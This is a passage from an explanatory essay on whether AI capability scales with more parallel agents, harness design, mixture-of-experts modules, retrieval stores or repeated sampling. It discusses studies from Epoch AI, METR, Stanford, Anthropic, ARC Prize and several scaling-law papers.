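The formula may overstate what large teams can achieve. It implies that, for any λ above zero, a company can reach any rate of progress by adding enough researchers at once. But if an experiment takes a month to run, adding ten thousand agents does not shorten it. In *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the research organisation Epoch AI argues that forecasters need to know how quickly technology increases the amount of research effort that people or machines can use at the same time, as well as how quickly it increases the total effort. Epoch AI still thinks that automating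 research will probably produce a technological explosion, but considers the usual case for it incomplete, especially on timing.

### Better models and better teamwork

Noah Smith, who published Naam's essays on his blog, isn't sure how much the argument about swarms matters while the underlying models keep improving at a steady and impressive rate. Even if Naam is right about copies of today's models, his claim may be of little use for predicting what AI systems will do in a few years. In the simple model above, a new language model that is ten times as likely to solve each of the harder problems helps as much as using ten times as many agents. It may also solve problems that no number of copies of the old model could solve.

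Naam's main point still holds under this reply, since the improvement comes from the model. A stronger objection is that training could change how much each additional agent contributes. OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, as Noam Brown described, and a curve measured on agents that learned to work alone may not apply to them. In Epoch AI's terms, such training would be a technology for using more research effort at once.

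Some support for this comes from *The Dot and the Swarm*, an essay in the newsletter One Useful Thing. Its author, who teaches managers, had expected people to need to design groups of agents carefully, much as they design companies. He now thinks he was wrong, and that AI can learn to organise work too. But agents could organise themselves well and still gain little from adding a thousandth member. Even Understanding AI, which presents swarms as a possible new scaling law, claims only that they can achieve substantially more in a given time, "at least up to a point", a claim Naam could accept.

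In the LessWrong discussion *we are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, one side argues that identical copies of a model should collaborate better than people because developers can apply any additional training to all of them, and each copy can understand what another writes. A sceptic replies that training a model on one task slightly degrades it on others, so a developer probably can't take a million copies, each trained on a different task, and merge them into one model that does all million tasks equally well. On whether copies would understand each other, he says that some mornings he can't understand code he wrote the night before. If the sceptic is right, the copies still have to share most of what they learn through text, and reading it takes time and tokens.

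### What speed makes feasible

Speed can change what a research group attempts. OpenAI's mathematics run used around 10,000 agents for 88 hours, or 880,000 agent-hours. A single agent would need about a century to work that long, or ten years even if a tenth of the agents would have been enough. Nobody would start such a run, so the project is practical only with many agents. Naam is right that the number of agents doesn't show what each contributed, and that someone still has to measure this. But the distinction between speed and ability matters less to a user whose problem would otherwise go unsolved.

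*From Grind to Grasp* explains that progress can accelerate in calendar time even as each improvement takes more work, if more contributors work in parallel and shared results keep them from repeating one another's work. Whether this happens depends on how quickly the difficulty grows, which is the same comparison between λ and β as in the forecasts.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel bases his case for rapid progress partly on how fast each agent works. In a passage quoted by Smith, he estimates that today's AIs work at about 10 times human speed and that, because they need no nights or weekends off, an automated researcher could do roughly 50 times as much in a week as a human. Naam's diminishing returns apply to adding agents, and making each agent faster partly avoids them. With λ at 0.5, 50 times as many researchers produce about 7 times the output, whereas researchers who each work 50 times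 faster produce 50 times the output, provided their experiments speed up as well. But many experiments in AI research are training runs, and thinking faster doesn't make a training run finish sooner.

### Anthropic's data

Naam ends his essay with predictions about what he calls a natural experiment in newly released data from Anthropic. A natural experiment is a comparison that arises without a researcher arranging it. His argument implies that using many more agents with the same model should bring only slightly more research progress on hard problems.

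Within weeks, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Zvi Mowshowitz summarises the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI's contribution to research. It also reported no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

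These findings count against Naam's wider scepticism about self-improvement, since one of his arguments in September was that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. They are not easy to check, because Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis and METR relied on private data and Anthropic's own capability index.

They also don't settle his claim about parallel agents. If Anthropic doubled its rate of progress by running 100 times as many agents of the same quality, λ would be only 0.15, which would fit his view well. If it did so by running only twice as many, λ would be 1 and he would be wrong. The models improved over the same period, so some of the acceleration must come from better agents. A test of his prediction would have to separate that from the effect of running more agents.

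## The case that capability comes from the model and its compute

On a third view, the number and arrangement of a system's parts matter less than the language model inside it and the computing power it uses. People who hold this view expect a composed system to beat a single agent mainly because it uses more compute. They also expect stronger models to make planners, critics and specialist agents unnecessary by doing their work. Comparing the two systems at equal compute can test the first claim. Testing the second requires results from several generations of models, to see whether the extra parts contribute less with each generation.

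### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), which Noam Brown applied to scripted teams of agents, draws on 70 years of AI research. In each of Sutton's examples, researchers build what they know about a problem into a program, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a method with less built-in knowledge and more computation overtakes theirs because the price of computation keeps falling exponentially. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

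If the pattern holds for scripted teams, they will help for a while and then hinder further progress. But Sutton expects two methods, learning and search, to keep improving as computation grows, and running a thousand agents on different approaches to one problem is a kind of search. His essay therefore counts more against hand-designed arrangements than against large numbers of agents. He does list "multiple agents" with space, objects and symmetries among the things developers should not build in, but he is discussing how an AI system represents the world. He also concedes that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, and someone who needs a working system this year may care only about that.

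### Foundation models and Drexler's services

Drexler described general ability as a collection of services in January 2019, a month before OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2. Foundation models later undermined the assumption, natural at the time, that developers would train a separate model for each task, beginning with the tasks that were cheapest to automate. A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains once on very broad data and then adapts to particular tasks with a little extra training or just a prompt.

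Suppose a separate model costs $10 million per task, while a foundation model costs $900 million plus $1 million per task. After spending $500 million, a developer of separate models covers 50 tasks and a developer of a foundation model covers none. After $1.1 billion, they cover 110 and 200. Someone who counted only tasks would see the foundation model's total rise quickly and might credit the growing number of components, although most of the cost and ability lie in the one model those components share.

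Specialised services still have a place, because a large general model costs more to run than a small one adapted to a single job such as translation. But such a service saves money without adding an ability that the general model lacked. The objection concerns only the breadth of a system and does not show what happens when several agents, all running on a foundation model, work on one problem.

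### Single agents and teams with equal budgets

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, Stanford University, 2026) compared one agent with five kinds of multi-agent team. The study used four models: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The questions came from two benchmarks, FRAMES and MuSiQue, and each required a chain of facts. For example, finding out when a composer's country of birth joined the European Union requires first identifying the country. The researchers kept only the MuSiQue questions with four such steps. The agents had no tools.

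Every system had the same cap on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. Prompts and final answers did not count toward the cap. The single agent could use all its thinking tokens in one call, while the agents in a team had to share theirs. The table shows average accuracy across the four models and two benchmarks.

| System | How it works | Cap of 100 tokens | 1,000 | 10,000 |
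|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One call | 29.0% | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Sequential | A planner sets ordered steps, and agents take them in turn | 36.4% | 37.9% | 38.7% |
| Parallel subtasks | Agents work on separate pieces at the same time | 32.2% | 36.9% | 39.9% |
| Parallel roles | Two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic each examine the whole question | 36.3% | 38.1% | 42.3% |
| Debate | Two agents answer, then criticise each other | 37.0% | 38.8% | 42.0% |
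| Ensemble | Several agents answer independently, and a judge picks one answer | 28.0% | 33.3% | 42.0% |

With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the single agent scored three points higher than the best team. With 10,000 tokens, three of the teams scored within a point of it, so the larger budget closed most of the gap but gave the teams no advantage.

These budgets were upper limits, and the teams generally used more of them than a single model did. On MuSiQue, with a 10,000-token cap, Qwen working alone used about 1,500 tokens on average and answered 27.1% of the questions correctly. The debate used about 4,500 tokens and the ensemble about 6,200, but each scored about 24.5%.

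The teams' lead at 100 tokens is misleading. Most of the sequential team's lead came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google's interface doesn't strictly enforce the token cap for that model. On FRAMES, the team scored 65.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and the single agent scored 36.8%, but the interface counted 281 thinking tokens for the team and 84 for the single agent. Even those counts are doubtful, because in one test with Gemini 2.5 Flash the interface reported 1,687 thinking tokens when the visible reasoning came to about 359. The results for Qwen and DeepSeek are more trustworthy, and with the largest budget the single agent beat every team on MuSiQue and roughly tied with the best ones on FRAMES.

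Changing the model made much more difference. Tran and Kiela also ran several versions of Gemini on MuSiQue with no cap on thinking. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with a preview of Gemini 3 Pro raised the single agent from 39.9% to 49.1% and the sequential team from 39.6% to 48.9%. Both gained about nine points, and the team did no better than the single agent with either model. This supports the view that capability comes from the model, but it can't show that a stronger model makes a team's contribution unnecessary, because the team hadn't helped the older model.

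### What a handoff can lose

Tran and Kiela explain their result with a theorem from information theory called the data processing inequality. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in the single agent's context, and M the messages that agents in a team pass to one another. If the agents write M using only what is in C, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A message may omit a fact that the next agent needs, but it cannot contain any information about the answer that was not already in C. So the team's lowest achievable error rate cannot be below the single agent's, because an ideal single agent could write the same message for itself and then decide as the team would have.

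Real language models do not make ideal use of their context, though, so a message from another agent can help even when it adds no information. For example, the number 391 already determines its prime factors, but a note listing them as 17 and 23 saves the reader a calculation. The theorem also assumes that the single agent has everything the team has, which is false when agents search different sources and their findings don't fit into one context window.

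The errors in the experiment partly support the explanation. Of 1,175 MuSiQue questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted with a 1,000-token cap, the single agent got 124 right that the sequential team got wrong, and the team got 72 right that the single agent got wrong. In 23 of the 124, the team had the correct answer in its reasoning but lost it before the end. The single agent did the same in 9 of the 72. More often, the team never reached the right answer. It considered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent, and tended to drift away from the question.

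The wider search sometimes helped. Together the two systems had a coverage of 39%, compared with 33% for the single agent, so the team would have been worth having if there had been a reliable way to choose between their answers.

### The conditions in which teams won

The theorem allows a team to win when a single agent uses its context badly. To create this situation, Tran and Kiela let Qwen reason about MuSiQue questions and then damaged the reasoning text before the model wrote its answer. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent still led the sequential team, by 24.3% to 21.7%. When they replaced 70%, the team led by 22.5% to 20.0%. Masking 70% of the words also put the team ahead, by about one point, but deleting the same share did not, and neither did adding as many as 30 irrelevant sentences on similar topics.

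The team scored 22.9% with undamaged text, and its score hardly changed under the heaviest replacement. This may be because the researchers damaged each agent's private reasoning but not the messages between agents. The experiment shows that splitting up work can protect it from severe corruption. It is weaker evidence about long, cluttered documents, because the irrelevant sentences were its closest match to ordinary clutter, and the team never came out ahead with them.

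The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* adds that teams benefited more when they ran on weaker models, a finding from Kim and colleagues, whom Tran and Kiela cite. In the Stanford data, however, excluding the 100-token budget, debate's largest gain over the single agent was with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four models. Debate scored 47.0% on MuSiQue at the 5,000-token cap, against 41.9% for the single agent. Adding a few lines to the single agent's prompt, telling it to consider several interpretations before answering, raised its score to 45.5%, statistically level with debate. Some of the apparent benefit of teamwork was therefore available without a team.

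### Anthropic's research system

A team of agents is more useful when its agents can gather new information. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans an investigation, saves the plan outside its context window and starts several subagents, often three to five at once. Each subagent searches for its part of the answer in a separate context window and returns a summary of what it found. The lead agent can then start more subagents or finish, and another agent adds the citations.

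A multi-agent system with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents did 90.2% better than a single Opus 4 agent on Anthropic's internal research test. This is a relative gain, and the company does not give the underlying scores, so it could mean a rise from 10% to 19% or from 40% to 76%.

The team also used far more compute. Teams of agents used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and single agents used about 4 times as many, so a team used nearly 4 times as many tokens as a single agent. Anthropic reports no test that gave a single agent as many tokens as a team. It says teams work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem".

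The evidence for this explanation comes from BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. Token use explained 80% of the variance in performance, and adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised the share to 95%. Anthropic measured the team's gain on a different test, so the 80% is not the share of that gain that tokens produced. The correlation between tokens and success also doesn't show what would happen if one agent received more tokens.

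A single agent might not have been able to use the extra compute. When asked to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed, while the team divided the work and succeeded. The extra compute helped here because the team could spread it over several context windows. This result counts against the view that structure hardly matters, even if compute accounted for most of the improvement.

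Other parts of the account fit the view better. Replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 gave a larger performance improvement than doubling the older model's token budget. Coordination also depended on rules that engineers had written. Early versions started as many as 50 subagents for simple queries, and vague instructions led several agents to run the same searches. The engineers added guidelines to the prompts, such as using one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, or more than ten subagents for complex research. These guidelines are the kind of built-in knowledge that Sutton expects learning to replace, and a model that could judge the necessary effort itself would not need them. Kim and colleagues also found that teams help less when one agent already does well, which suggests that better models may reduce the benefit of teams.

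### The ARC-AGI-3 harness gap

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting, and is scored on how efficiently it uses its actions compared with people. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the benchmark, ran the same model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in two harnesses. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% in one and 99.9% in the other.

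The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own context management, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and summarises what came before when the record gets too long, a step called compaction.

OpenAI had already noticed the effect of these settings on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on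 compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as many output tokens.

More compute can't explain the gap for GPT-6 Astra either. ARC Prize tested the model at six levels of reasoning effort, with these scores and total costs.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
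| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The adapter was cheaper at every level of reasoning effort, and with no reasoning effort it scored 34 points higher than the standard harness at maximum effort. On games that both harnesses solved at the same effort level, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens in total.

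The model also mattered a great deal. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the like-for-like comparison is between the two OpenAI models' scores in the standard harness, which were 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra. But the harness mattered at least as much with the better model. OpenAI's context management added 25 points for Sol and 37 for Astra, though on different sets of games.

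It is debatable which score better describes the model. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained, so the standard harness removes something they normally rely on. ARC Prize replies that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions, which also allow a fair comparison between companies. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use but rejects harnesses built for the benchmark.

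Extra agents or tools did not produce the improvement, whichever score one prefers. Both harnesses run a single agent, and ARC Prize leaves tools such as code execution off by default. A graph of success against the number of agents would show both results at one agent, 37 points apart.

Compaction is meant to preserve what a single agent has already worked out, though it could also be counted as an extra component. In the terms of the Stanford theorem, the standard harness forces a handoff after every action, because the model passes on its notes M and loses the rest of its reasoning C. The adapter prevents much of that loss. The gap therefore shows how much the assembly matters and supports the argument that handoffs hurt performance.

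Adding tools can also help. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 reached 99.95% after engineers gave it a stored history of each game and basic tools for running commands and handling files. The model's official score is 30.16%. The agent wrote 734 scripts across 25 games, some to check its ideas about the rules. This is the vendor's own result, and the harness changed the model's memory and tools together, so the effect of the tools can't be separated from that of the memory. GPT-6 Astra reached almost the same score without these tools, as one would expect if stronger models can do on their own what weaker models need tools for, but a fair test would run both models with the same memory.

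## Do modules inside one model follow a scaling law?

Of the components a developer can add, modules trained into a single model come closest to following the scaling laws for parameters and data. Researchers have fitted formulas for how performance changes with the number of "expert" sub-networks in a mixture-of-experts model, and with the size of the text store that some models search before they answer. Adding experts keeps lowering the loss over a wide range, provided the model trains for long enough. Most of the benefit of enlarging a text store comes from the first increases in size.

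### How a router chooses experts

Most language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers combine information from different tokens, and feed-forward layers, which hold most of the parameters, process each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces a feed-forward layer with many parallel versions, called experts. A small network called a router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. Their outputs are then added together, weighted by score. Researchers call a model without experts dense, because each token uses all the model's parameters.

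If a layer has 64 experts and each token is processed by only one, the layer holds about 64 times as many parameters as a layer with one expert but does almost the same amount of arithmetic per token. The number of modules can therefore grow while compute per token stays nearly fixed, which is not true of agents or model calls.

### A law in model size and number of experts

Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, trained 168 models, some dense and the rest with 2 to 512 experts per layer. They fitted the loss L with this formula, using logarithms to base 10:

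log L = a log N + b log Ê + c log N log Ê + d

N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token. Ê is an adjusted count of experts, which levels off as the true count gets very large. With the best routing method, a is −0.082, b is −0.108, c is 0.009 and d is 1.104.

Without the term in c, this would be a power law in model size multiplied by a power law in experts. Because c is positive, the benefit of adding experts shrinks as the model grows. The exponent for experts is b + c log N, which is −0.036 when N is 100 million, so doubling Ê cuts the loss by 2.5%. When N is 10 billion, the exponent is −0.018 and the same doubling cuts the loss by 1.2%. The exponent reaches zero at 937 billion parameters, where adding experts would stop helping.

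With these coefficients, 64 experts give a 1-billion-parameter model the same loss as a dense model 3.1 times as large. For a 100-billion-parameter model, the factor is only 1.5.

Clark and colleagues also varied how many experts each token visits and how many layers contain experts. Those choices changed the law in N and E, but hardly changed the version written in compute per token and total parameters. The number of experts therefore seems to matter mainly because it determines how many parameters the model stores. That makes the law more about parameters than modules, which fits the view that capability comes from the model and its compute.

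### Longer training and smaller experts

Clark and colleagues trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens. By Hoffmann's rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a dense model of about 6.5 billion parameters, so their forecasts for much larger models apply to undertrained models. Undertraining is a particular problem for experts, because each one learns only from the tokens it receives.

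Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, varied the length of training from 16 to 130 billion tokens. They also varied granularity, G, which is the normal width of a feed-forward layer divided by the width of one expert. At a granularity of 4, each expert is a quarter of the usual width and each token visits four times as many, so compute per token hardly changes. Their fitted law is

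L(N, D, G) = 0.47 + (18.1 + 2.1 / G^0.58) / N^0.115 + 30.8 / D^0.147

Here N is the total number of parameters, including those of idle experts, and D is the number of training tokens. According to the formula, splitting 64 experts into 1,024, each a sixteenth as wide so that the total size stays constant, lowers the loss as much as making the whole model 2.1 times larger. Even with unlimited splitting, the reduction would be no greater than that from making the model 2.6 times larger.

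*The power of fine-grained experts* (2025) illustrates why splitting experts into smaller ones helps, using the example of a model that must handle three topics in three languages. With large experts, the model needs nine, one for each combination of topic and language. If each token can be sent to two smaller experts, six are enough, three for topics and three for languages.

Contrary to Clark, Krajewski and colleagues conclude that the advantage of expert models over dense models grows with scale when model size, data and granularity are all well chosen. They predict that an expert model trained with 10^20 operations matches a dense model trained with 20 times as many, and that the factor passes 40 at 10^25 operations. The second figure is a long extrapolation, because their largest model had 3.7 billion parameters and would have needed only about 3 × 10^21 operations to train on 130 billion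 tokens, even if every parameter had been active.

The two results are compatible. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) combines them in one formula, fitted to more than 280 models. The benefit of experts shrinks as the model grows if the number of tokens is fixed, and increases with the number of tokens if the model's size is fixed. A developer who adds experts should therefore use the same compute to train a model with fewer parameters per token on more tokens. At 10^20 operations, the best dense model has 1.7 billion parameters and trains on 9.7 billion tokens, while the best model with 32 experts uses 669 million parameters per token and trains on 24.9 billion tokens.

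### The advantage over a dense model

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, measured the advantage as the compute multiplier of an expert model over a dense model with the same loss. They trained over 300 models and fitted

multiplier = Â^(1.23 − 0.0761 log C − 0.117 log G + 0.0167 (log G)²)

C is the training compute of the expert model. Â is roughly the share of experts that each token uses, plus 0.0163. G, the granularity, is twice the width of the model's token vectors divided by the width of an expert, which is half the value in Krajewski's formula for the same expert. The table applies the formula to layers with a granularity of 12 in which each token uses 8 experts. It uses base 10 for the logarithm of C and base 2 for the logarithm of G, which reproduces the paper's own prediction.

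| Experts in the layer | Share used per token | Multiplier at 10^20 operations | Multiplier at 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 25% | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 64 | 12.5% | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| 128 | 6.2% | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| 256 | 3.1% | 4.5 | 7.2 |
| 512 | 1.6% | 5.5 | 9.4 |
| 1,024 | 0.8% | 6.4 | 11.2 |

At the larger budget, going from 32 experts to 64 raises the multiplier by 51%, while going from 512 to 1,024 raises it by 20%. The multiplier given by the formula stays below 15 at that budget, however many experts a developer adds. The returns diminish, but far more slowly than in MacNet's agent networks, which reached a plateau within 64 nodes.

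Tian and colleagues tested the prediction at about 10^22 operations, well beyond the budgets they had used for the fit. They trained an expert model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of which are used for each token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion, both on the same trillion tokens. The final losses differed by less than 0.01, and on a set of benchmarks the expert model averaged 45.5 and the dense model 44.0. Since the dense model did about seven times as much arithmetic per token, the sevenfold advantage held. I find this test more convincing than a good fit to existing data, though it compares only one pair of models.

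The multiplier is still well below Krajewski's factor of 20. Tian and colleagues attribute part of the gap to Krajewski's sparser baseline and to using the same training settings throughout. *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* (2026) supports the second explanation. The best learning rate and batch size differ between a dense model and a very sparse one, even when both use the same number of parameters per token and the same data. An experiment that tunes only one of the two models may therefore exaggerate that model's advantage.

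### Memory and communication

Counting only operations overstates the advantage of expert models, because idle experts still occupy memory. Ludziejewski and colleagues calculated the best number of experts for a model that must fit on one 80-gigabyte graphics processor (GPU). The best number is at least 32 with a training budget of 10^21 operations, 8 with 10^23, and 1, a dense model, with 10^24. It falls because a larger training budget calls for a larger model, which leaves less memory for idle parameters.

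Moving tokens between experts also takes time. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, fitted a law to models with up to 79 billion parameters:

L = 0.31 + 8.46 / N^0.105 + 88.3 / D^0.207 + 0.183 / (1 − S)^0.125 + 0.712 / ((1 − S)^0.557 N^0.170 G^0.951)

S is the share of parameters not used for a given token. As before, N is the total number of parameters, and G is the width of a normal layer divided by that of an expert. Only the exponents for D and G can be determined individually from the data. For a given number of training operations, the predicted loss kept falling as S rose, up to 98.5%, the highest value in the data.

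On real hardware, the best model was less sparse. The experts are on different GPUs, so tokens have to travel to them and back. On 512 GPUs, the sparsest design took 1.7 times as long per useful operation as the densest. With 32 GPUs and five days, the sparsest model could not finish its prescribed training. Allowing for this, Sarkar and colleagues found a less sparse model with a predicted loss 0.031 lower. Coordinating modules therefore takes time even inside one network, and a fixed cluster has a best number of modules.

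### Which abilities improve

As loss falls, some abilities can improve more than others. *Mixture of Parrots* (2024) found that expert models matched dense models of the same total size on tasks that depend on memorised facts, but did worse on reasoning. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) found that among models with identical loss, those that used more compute per token reasoned more accurately.

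The difference may arise because an idle expert can store facts for later tokens but does no computation on the current one. Tian's two models fit this explanation only partly. The expert model scored 12 points lower than the dense one on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, but 6 points higher on a set of competition mathematics problems. The sevenfold multiplier may therefore be too high for a user who cares about reasoning.

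### The size of a text store

Retrieval adds knowledge without adding parameters. The system searches a large collection of text for passages related to the user's question and puts them in the model's prompt. (Systems can retrieve tools from a catalogue in a similar way, but a tool still has to be used correctly once the system has found it.)

*Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (2024) built a store of 1.4 trillion tokens and varied how much of it the models could search. On questions that require a lot of factual knowledge, a small model with retrieval could beat a larger one without it. Indexing a text to make it searchable takes less compute than training on it, so models with retrieval performed better for the same training compute.

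*To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) fitted a scaling law to parameters, training tokens and tokens in the retrieval store. The law's predictions were off by an average of 6.3% for combinations of model size and training length left out of the fit, and by 11% for model sizes left out entirely. The gain from retrieval depended on the model's size and training, so a formula with a separate, fixed term for the store fitted less well.

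Enlarging the store soon brought little further gain. In the median case, a store with as many tokens as the model has parameters provided 91% of the largest gain observed. For a model with 1 billion parameters, going from 1 billion tokens to 20 billion would add only the remaining 9%. This is probably because the model reads only a few passages per question, so extra text helps only when it contains a better passage than those already in the store. However, the experiments stopped at 20 tokens per parameter. The 1.4-trillion-token store would hold 140 per parameter for a model with 10 billion parameters, so the law can't be used to predict how much a store of that size adds.

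### Joint training and separately built parts

Experts are easier to scale than agents partly because developers train them together. The experts and the router start untrained and adjust to one another as training reduces a single loss, on next-token prediction. Once one expert handles a kind of token well, training the others to handle it too does little to reduce the loss further. The experts also output vectors that the rest of the network has learned to use, so they don't need to communicate through written messages.

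One of the three routing methods in Clark's experiments shows how much the experts adapt. It used a fixed rule instead of a learned router, dividing each token's identification number by the number of experts and using the remainder to choose one. The rule ignores what the token means. This method performed worst of the three, but its loss still fell as the number of experts grew, and the same formula fitted the results. Nobody had to decide in advance what each expert should know, because each learned to handle the tokens it received. When a developer adds an agent to a team with fixed models, the agent can't adapt in this way.

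In theory, choosing among many experts also adds little error. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives an upper bound on the error of an expert model, in which the routing term grows with the logarithm of the number of experts. If each token is sent to one expert, going from 64 to 1,024 experts raises that term by about half. The bound applies when the router learns from the same data as the experts, so it doesn't cover an orchestrator that has to choose among agents it has never been trained to use.

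The smoothness is also partly because researchers count experts of identical size and shape and measure loss instead of success on tasks.

Expert scaling curves are hard to apply to a system assembled from finished parts, mainly because each point on a curve is a separate training run. A model with 64 experts and a model with 128 are each trained from the start with that number. Comparing them does not show what would happen if a developer attached 64 more experts to a finished model, and it is even less useful for predicting the effect of adding an agent built by another company. An added part might repeat what the system can already do or produce output that the other parts use badly, and there would be no shared training to correct either fault.

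A retrieval store is a partial exception, since a developer can build it separately and enlarge it without retraining the model. This can work because the store supplies ordinary text, which the model has already learned to read. Adding documents is more like adding data than adding an agent, because an agent also makes decisions that the rest of the system has to handle.

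## Does asking a model more times make it more accurate?

The simplest component a developer can add to a finished model is another call to it, which requires no retraining and no communication between agents. The model answers the same question again, and the answer may differ because the model picks its words partly at random. With enough repeats, one of the answers will probably be right, but whether accuracy rises depends on how the system chooses which answer to return. Accuracy can keep rising for thousands of calls if the system has a reliable way to check answers. If it takes a vote instead, accuracy levels off much sooner, and on some sets of questions it then falls.

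### Coverage over thousands of attempts

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Bradley Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how coverage grows with the number of attempts. They tested models on mathematical word problems (GSM8K and the harder MATH), mathematical statements to prove in the formal language Lean (MiniF2F), competitive programming problems (CodeContests), and real software faults from GitHub (SWE-bench Lite). The models made up to 10,000 independent attempts at each problem, but only up to 250 on SWE-bench Lite, because each attempt there is a whole session of reading and editing code.

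Coverage rose on all five tasks. On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Gemma-2B, a very small model, went from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests with 10,000 attempts. The exception was Pythia, a family of older models, which solved no CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts.

The relationship between coverage c and the number of attempts k often fitted the formula

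c ≈ exp(a k^b)

where a and b are negative constants. Each doubling of k then shrinks the logarithm of coverage by a fixed fraction. A curve of this form through the two SWE-bench figures has a = −1.84 and b = −0.21, and it would predict coverage of about 61% at 500 attempts and 65% at 1,000. When coverage is already high, the formula is nearly a power law in the share of unsolved problems.

This is closer to a scaling law than anything MacNet's agent networks produced, and it covers four orders of magnitude in the number of attempts. But Brown and colleagues say that the fit is less exact than for training laws, and one model clearly departed from it on MiniF2F. The formula also approaches 100% as attempts increase, which can't be right if the model has no chance of solving some problems.

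If a model solves a given problem with probability θ per attempt, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − θ)^n, which falls exponentially. Coverage across many problems follows a slower power law, which *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives from the spread of difficulty between problems. If the values of θ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance that all n attempts fail is 1/(n + 1), so nine attempts miss 10% of the problems and 99 attempts miss 1%. If θ were one half for every problem, nine attempts would miss only 0.2%. With a spread of difficulty, the model solves the easy problems quickly, but there are always some left that it almost never solves.

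The spread also means that average accuracy isn't enough to predict coverage. A model with a 10% chance of solving each problem reaches 88% coverage in 20 attempts. A model that always solves the same tenth of the problems and never solves the rest has the same average accuracy, but its coverage stays at 10% however many attempts it makes.

### Finding the correct answer

Lean has a proof checker, but the two sets of word problems had no automatic check, so Brown and colleagues tried three ways of choosing among the model's answers. One took the most common answer. Another took the answer that scored highest on a reward model, a network trained to score answers. The third took a vote, weighting each answer by that score.

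On MATH, increasing the number of attempts per problem from 100 to 10,000 raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, from 82.9% to 98.4%. The best accuracy from any of the three methods for choosing a final answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%, so the system still answered more than half of the problems incorrectly.

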